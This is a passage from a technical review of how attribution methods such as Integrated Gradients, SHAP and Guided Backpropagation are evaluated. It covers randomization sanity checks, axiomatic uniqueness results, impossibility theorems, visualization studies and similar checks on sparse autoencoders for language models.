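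If a method gave the same map whether the model was trained on true or shuffled labels, it could not be explaining how images relate to labels. The critics give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stayed the same after the diagnoses were shuffled, a doctor could learn nothing from it about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. IG again gave a mixed result. Many attributions changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained clear, especially on MNIST. The study warns that an analyst who only looked at the picture could mistake the map from the network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate one.

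One NIPS reviewer was not fully convinced by this test, because the features that help a network memorize an image might also help classify it, and then even a faithful map would change little. This seems a fair point about which pixels a map highlights. It applies less to the signs, because there is no particular reason for a stroke that counts towards "3" in one network to do so in a network that memorized random labels.

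### How the input dominates the product

Adebayo and his coauthors explain the lasting resemblance much as the note explains the 0.4. IG multiplies a term that depends on the network by the difference between the input and the baseline, which doesn't depend on the network. They multiplied each of a set of ImageNet photographs by two different random vectors and found that the products stayed similar even when the vectors differed drastically. They concluded that methods of this type "could conceivably mostly return the input" when the gradients are noisy, as they often are.

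The reviewer who had questioned the label test thought the effect held mainly for MNIST. The reviewer's more fundamental objection was that multiplying by the input gives zero a special role. That makes some sense for MNIST, where zero means no ink, but in a photograph black is just another colour.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the explanation by computing IG with and without the multiplier. On Inception, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third stage of randomization on, while the usual IG maps still showed the object. SSIM was almost twice as high with the multiplier. The rank correlation was close to zero for both versions, so it did not reflect the obvious visual difference.

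Kokhlikyan and her coauthors also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Unlike with images, the attributions from both versions of IG changed thoroughly when the weights were randomized. A word enters the network as a long list of numbers, and analysts add up the attributions of those numbers to get one score for the word. Positive and negative attributions cancel in the sum, and the list has no visible shape that could survive randomization as the outline of a bird does.

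Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at attributions both with and without the multiplier. Without it, the scores no longer add up to the change in output. They are average slopes, which describe how strongly the network responds to each pixel along the path rather than how much each pixel contributed.

### Is the resemblance a mistake?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* works through a linear network, $f(x) = w\cdot x$, which shows why the two sides could read the same evidence differently. Suppose three pixels have brightness 1, 0.5 and 0, and the trained network has weights 2, −1 and 3. With a black baseline, IG gives 2, −0.5 and 0, which add up to the output of 1.5. The paper's formula gives half of each value because it has an extra factor of $\alpha$ inside the integral, so it violates completeness. This error doesn't affect the argument, because halving every score changes neither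 the ranking nor the rescaled picture.

Replacing the weights with −1, 1.5 and 2 changes the attributions to −1, 0.75 and 0. If the signs are kept, the ranking reverses completely and the correlation is −1. If the signs are dropped, the brightest pixel ranks first and the black one last in both networks, so the correlation is 1.

Both sets of attributions are correct. A linear network with random weights gets more of its score, up or down, from bright pixels than from dim ones, and nothing from black ones. A method that hid this brightness pattern to pass the test would describe the network wrongly. On this view, which is roughly Sundararajan and Taly's, the 0.4 is an artefact of the metric. The image's brightness sets a minimum similarity between the two maps, and once the randomized network's map reaches that minimum, it is as different from the original as this comparison allows.

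Adebayo and colleagues' concern is that people look at the picture, and if a digit would appear in it whatever the network's weights were, seeing the digit is no evidence that the network has learned to recognize digits. Sundararajan and Taly's argument about correct attributions doesn't answer this concern, and they partly accept it. They agree that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and they call for more work on how to draw the pictures.

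The multiplier makes some IG maps more suspect than others. A white digit on a black background will show up for almost any network, so its appearance in a map means little. Barely visible pen marks on an X-ray are nearly as bright as the tissue around them, so the multiplier alone would not make them stand out. If they do stand out, the contrast must come from the slopes, which depend on the network.

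## What axioms and experiments can each establish

### Do randomization tests measure the method?

When a saliency map stays the same after the network's weights are randomized, the attribution method may not depend on the network. But the choice of images can produce the same result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight the digit, and both may be correct.

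Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on. They designed tasks in which a network has to ignore part of the picture. For example, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST digit, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. They also paired ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, so that only one photograph in each pair determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

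So Guided Backpropagation does depend on the network, at least on some tasks. But Adebayo's team found that it mostly redraws the input on ordinary photographs. The evidence for dependence on the network is a set of example maps without similarity scores, and it doesn't cover Integrated Gradients (IG). Yona and Greenfeld's point that the test may be too easy is more damaging, because if both methods pass on a well-designed task, the test gives no reason to prefer either.

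Binder and colleagues found that the weight-randomization test can also rank methods in the wrong order. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better than IG, gradient times input and the plain gradient, although it does worse than all three on the randomization test.

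They blame this partly on noise. The similarity measure SSIM depends on how two maps vary together. Two maps of pure noise don't vary together, so their SSIM is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so a method can pass because its maps are noisy. IG has this problem to a lesser degree because it averages gradients.

Randomizing from the top down also leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test, so strongly active neurons there stay strongly active. Suppose two neurons with activations of 10 and 1 feed into a third, whose weights are drawn at random from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The weaker neuron makes the larger contribution only about 6% of the time. The regions of the image that activate the lower layers most will therefore tend to dominate the map both before and after randomization. Some networks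 also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. In one such network, ResNet-34, Binder and his coauthors found that randomizing a single layer left the scores for the 1,000 labels clearly correlated with the original scores, in which case a correct map should not change much either.

Replacing patches, however, is no more reliable a test. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined tests of this type on a network that classified small CIFAR-10 photographs with 86% accuracy. They scored four attribution methods and an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Gradient times input came first when they replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, but SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, came first when they used random colours. They also tried replacing the lowest-scoring pixels, which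 should hardly affect the output if the method is good. In that test, gradient times input came last and the edge detector was one of the two best.

The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and his coauthors measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. The result comes from one network and the paper offers it as an illustration, but it supports the complaint IG's inventors made in 2017 about such experiments.

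The randomization tests remain useful despite most of these criticisms if researchers treat passing as necessary but not sufficient. A method that gives the same map for every network cannot explain any of them, and neither Yona and Greenfeld nor Binder and colleagues dispute this. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as pass or fail, never to rank the methods that pass. Even a failure is meaningful only if randomization changed the network's behaviour enough that a correct map would have changed too.

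### The same logic applied to sparse autoencoders

Researchers have since run similar checks on sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature in this field, corresponds to a concept.

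In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A separate language model described what activated each feature, then used that description to predict where the feature would be active. The prediction scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. When the researchers replaced the input words with noise as a control, the scores were near chance.

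The prediction scores did not reflect a difference in the features themselves. In random networks, the features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens (words or pieces of words), while in trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in the later layers. The task seems to matter, as with saliency maps. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess games in which sparse autoencoders found considerably more structure in trained models than in random ones.

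*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. It compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose directions had to stay close to random starting values.

| Measure | Kept close to random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
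| Editing facts by changing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The standard measures are stronger than these numbers make them look, because a direction described as "close" to its starting point could still turn about 37 degrees from it, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6, so the measures do respond to training. But a high score is still poor evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's real features.

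### Do axioms pick out a trustworthy method?

Tomsett and colleagues argue that axioms cannot establish whether attributions match what a network does. They point out that giving every pixel the same score satisfies several proposed axioms, including implementation invariance. IG's axioms are stricter, because its dummy rule gives no credit to pixels that the network ignores. But even a set of axioms that only one method satisfies may not establish much, as Sundararajan later showed.

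Sundararajan and Najmi studied the Shapley value, the game-theory formula behind the Shapley-Shubik method of adding features in every order and averaging. A well-known theorem shows that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies certain axioms, and many researchers cite this in its favour. But the theorem doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be absent, and different answers give different methods. Baseline Shapley gives an absent feature its baseline value, as Shapley-Shubik does. SHAP, in the form that Sundararajan and Najmi analyse, averages the model's output over the data that match the input on the features already added.

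The second choice can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model takes two features, $x$ and $y$, and computes $y^2$. In nearly all the data, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, equally often, so the average output is about 2.5. One rare example has $x = 5$ and $y = 5$, so its output is 25. Either value is enough to identify this example, so each feature gets half of the difference from the average, 11.25, though $x$ has no effect on the output. The same thing happened with real data when Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the averaging method gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

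They then proved uniqueness theorems for both Baseline Shapley and IG. The two lists of axioms differ in one entry:

- Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity. If the output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature must not lower its attribution.
- IG satisfies proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, then attributions must be proportional to the feature values.

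With a zero baseline, the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ has an output of 216 at the input (5, 1). IG divides this into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find IG's result "a bit more principled" here, but both axioms sound reasonable, and choosing a single method means giving one of them up.

### What complete and linear methods can fail to reveal

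Many users want to know how changing a feature would change the model's output. A rejected loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a developer may ask whether a classifier responds to a watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that attributions from any complete and linear method, including IG and SHAP, can be useless for such questions.

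One feature is enough to see why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, completeness forces the attribution to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. What the function does near 2 has no influence on it:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\min(2x, 3 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
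| $\max(x/2, 3 - 3x)$ | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1/2 |

The top three functions have the same attribution, but a small increase in $x$ raises the output of one, leaves another unchanged and lowers the third. The function in the bottom row has a negative attribution even though increasing $x$ raises its output. The gradient of $\min(x, 1)$ is zero at $x = 2$, which is the right answer for someone who wants to know what a small change would do. IG's inventors used this function as a toy network and faulted the plain gradient for being zero there.

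The theorem covers any rule for deciding between two kinds of behaviour near the input, such as rising and falling, from the attributions alone. Call the rule's worst-case success rate on rising networks its specificity, and its worst-case success rate on falling networks its sensitivity. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip gets 0.5 on each, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

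The theorem needs two main assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The possible networks must also include functions that behave in a given way near the input and vary freely elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal the effect of a change.

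This is a worst-case result, so attribution might still be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and his coauthors therefore looked at averages over a simple family, $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, and report that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. This depends on the baseline more than their statement of the result suggests. Take $n = 2$, an input of 1, and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, the average attribution is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which is 31% of the time. If the baseline is fixed at 0.8, which also meets the stated conditions, the attribution is $0.36a - 0.2$ and the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

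IG's numbers still correctly divide up the difference between two outputs. The theorem applies when people use them to answer a different question. For the pen marks on the X-rays, a developer could use the same X-ray with the marks erased as the baseline. Every other pixel would then get zero, and the marks' attributions would add up to exactly the effect of erasing them, which a black baseline doesn't guarantee. But the developer could measure that effect without IG, by running the network on the X-ray with and without the marks.

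### More axioms for the choice of path

Xu and colleagues used further axioms to try to settle which baseline and path to use for images. Their method, Blur Integrated Gradients, replaces the dimmed copies of the image with blurred ones. They worry that a path may add features as well as remove them, making the network respond to something that isn't in the photograph. With a random-noise baseline, for example, IG highlighted spurious spots outside a starfish.

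The axioms come from scale-space theory, which studies images at different levels of detail. The main one, causality, requires that further blurring never create a new light or dark spot or strengthen an existing one. The others require that the blur treat all directions alike, that two blurs in a row equal one larger blur, and that the image change continuously as the blur increases. Among methods that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, only Gaussian blur satisfies them all.

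In one photograph, of a carton that the network classified as "eggnog", Blur IG highlighted the printed label while ordinary IG highlighted the top of the carton. Xu and her coauthors tested similar containers without a printed label, and the network classified them as "water jug". This is better evidence for Blur IG's explanation than the look of its map, though it is a single case.

The new axioms constrain only the image, so the network might still give a heavily blurred photograph a high score for some label. The analyst also has to choose a maximum blur strong enough to remove all information, so Blur IG doesn't entirely eliminate the baseline. If the output depends on only one pixel, Blur IG still gives that pixel the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the path, so it fails in the same way as IG in the table above.

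### Do viewers read the attributions correctly?

Sundararajan and Taly ended their 2018 note by calling for better ways to draw attributions. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (2019), they and three colleagues, including Xu, found that the usual pictures hide most of the attribution.

The usual rescaling leaves most pixels almost black because a few have far higher attributions than the rest. For the fireboat photograph, the attribution map showed little more than the top 500 pixels, which held only 7.7% of the total attribution. A viewer would see the water jets on the left and miss both the boat and the jets on the right. Across 63 images, about 150,000 of roughly a million pixels were needed to cover 80% of the attribution. The pattern was similar for IG, gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation.

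They propose four principles:

- Graphical integrity means that brightness should match the numbers, with different colours for positive and negative.
- Coverage means that most of the important features should be visible.
- Morphological clarity means that shapes should be clear and free of specks.
- Layer separation means that the viewer should be able to see both the attributions and the original image.

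These principles conflict. To improve coverage, the team clipped the highest attributions, giving every pixel above a threshold the same brightness. In the fireboat picture, covering 75% of the positive attribution means showing pixels 25 times fainter than the brightest one. Their brightness is about 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which looks black. Clipping the top 1% raises it to about 50, which is visible, but the viewer can no longer tell the strongest pixels apart. For clarity, the team filled small holes and removed isolated specks, and for layer separation they outlined the important regions. Removing specks could also erase a thin pen mark, and the team acknowledges that cleaning up a map may hide a network's reliance on a noisy texture.

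Five ophthalmologists then compared the pictures for a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. On 87 images, they preferred the ordinary picture to the clipped one by about two to one. The clipped picture missed important features less often but highlighted more features that the doctors considered irrelevant. The researchers think they clipped too much. On 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines to the clipped picture, again by about two to one.

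The attributions were identical in each comparison, so the doctors' opinions of the explanation changed only because of how it was drawn. But we can't tell from their preferences which picture was more accurate, because the network may be using something that a doctor considers irrelevant. One map highlighted a notch at the edge of the photograph, which has nothing to do with the disease, and the authors suspect that the network had learned to associate certain cameras with certain diagnoses. A doctor might rate that map poorly, even though a developer would need to know what it shows.

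### Tests with a known answer

Judging an attribution's accuracy requires knowing the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues found it by changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recording the model's output, using five tabular and three image datasets. They then checked if attributions could predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all.

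IG and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. IG with an all-zero baseline was generally worse than IG with each feature at its minimum. On tabular data the plain gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better, but on images every method was close to guessing. The questions favour local methods, though people do use IG to answer them. IG also used only 20 steps, the low end of what its inventors recommend.

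Bilodeau and his coauthors suggest answering such questions by running the network many times on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to ten pixels matters, with no false alarms, if the output cannot change too steeply. That is a lot of computation for one question about ten pixels, but the method has a guarantee that IG lacks.

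Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. They trained four designs of autoencoder to recover those directions. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but one recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. This difference could be measured only because the true directions were known. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.
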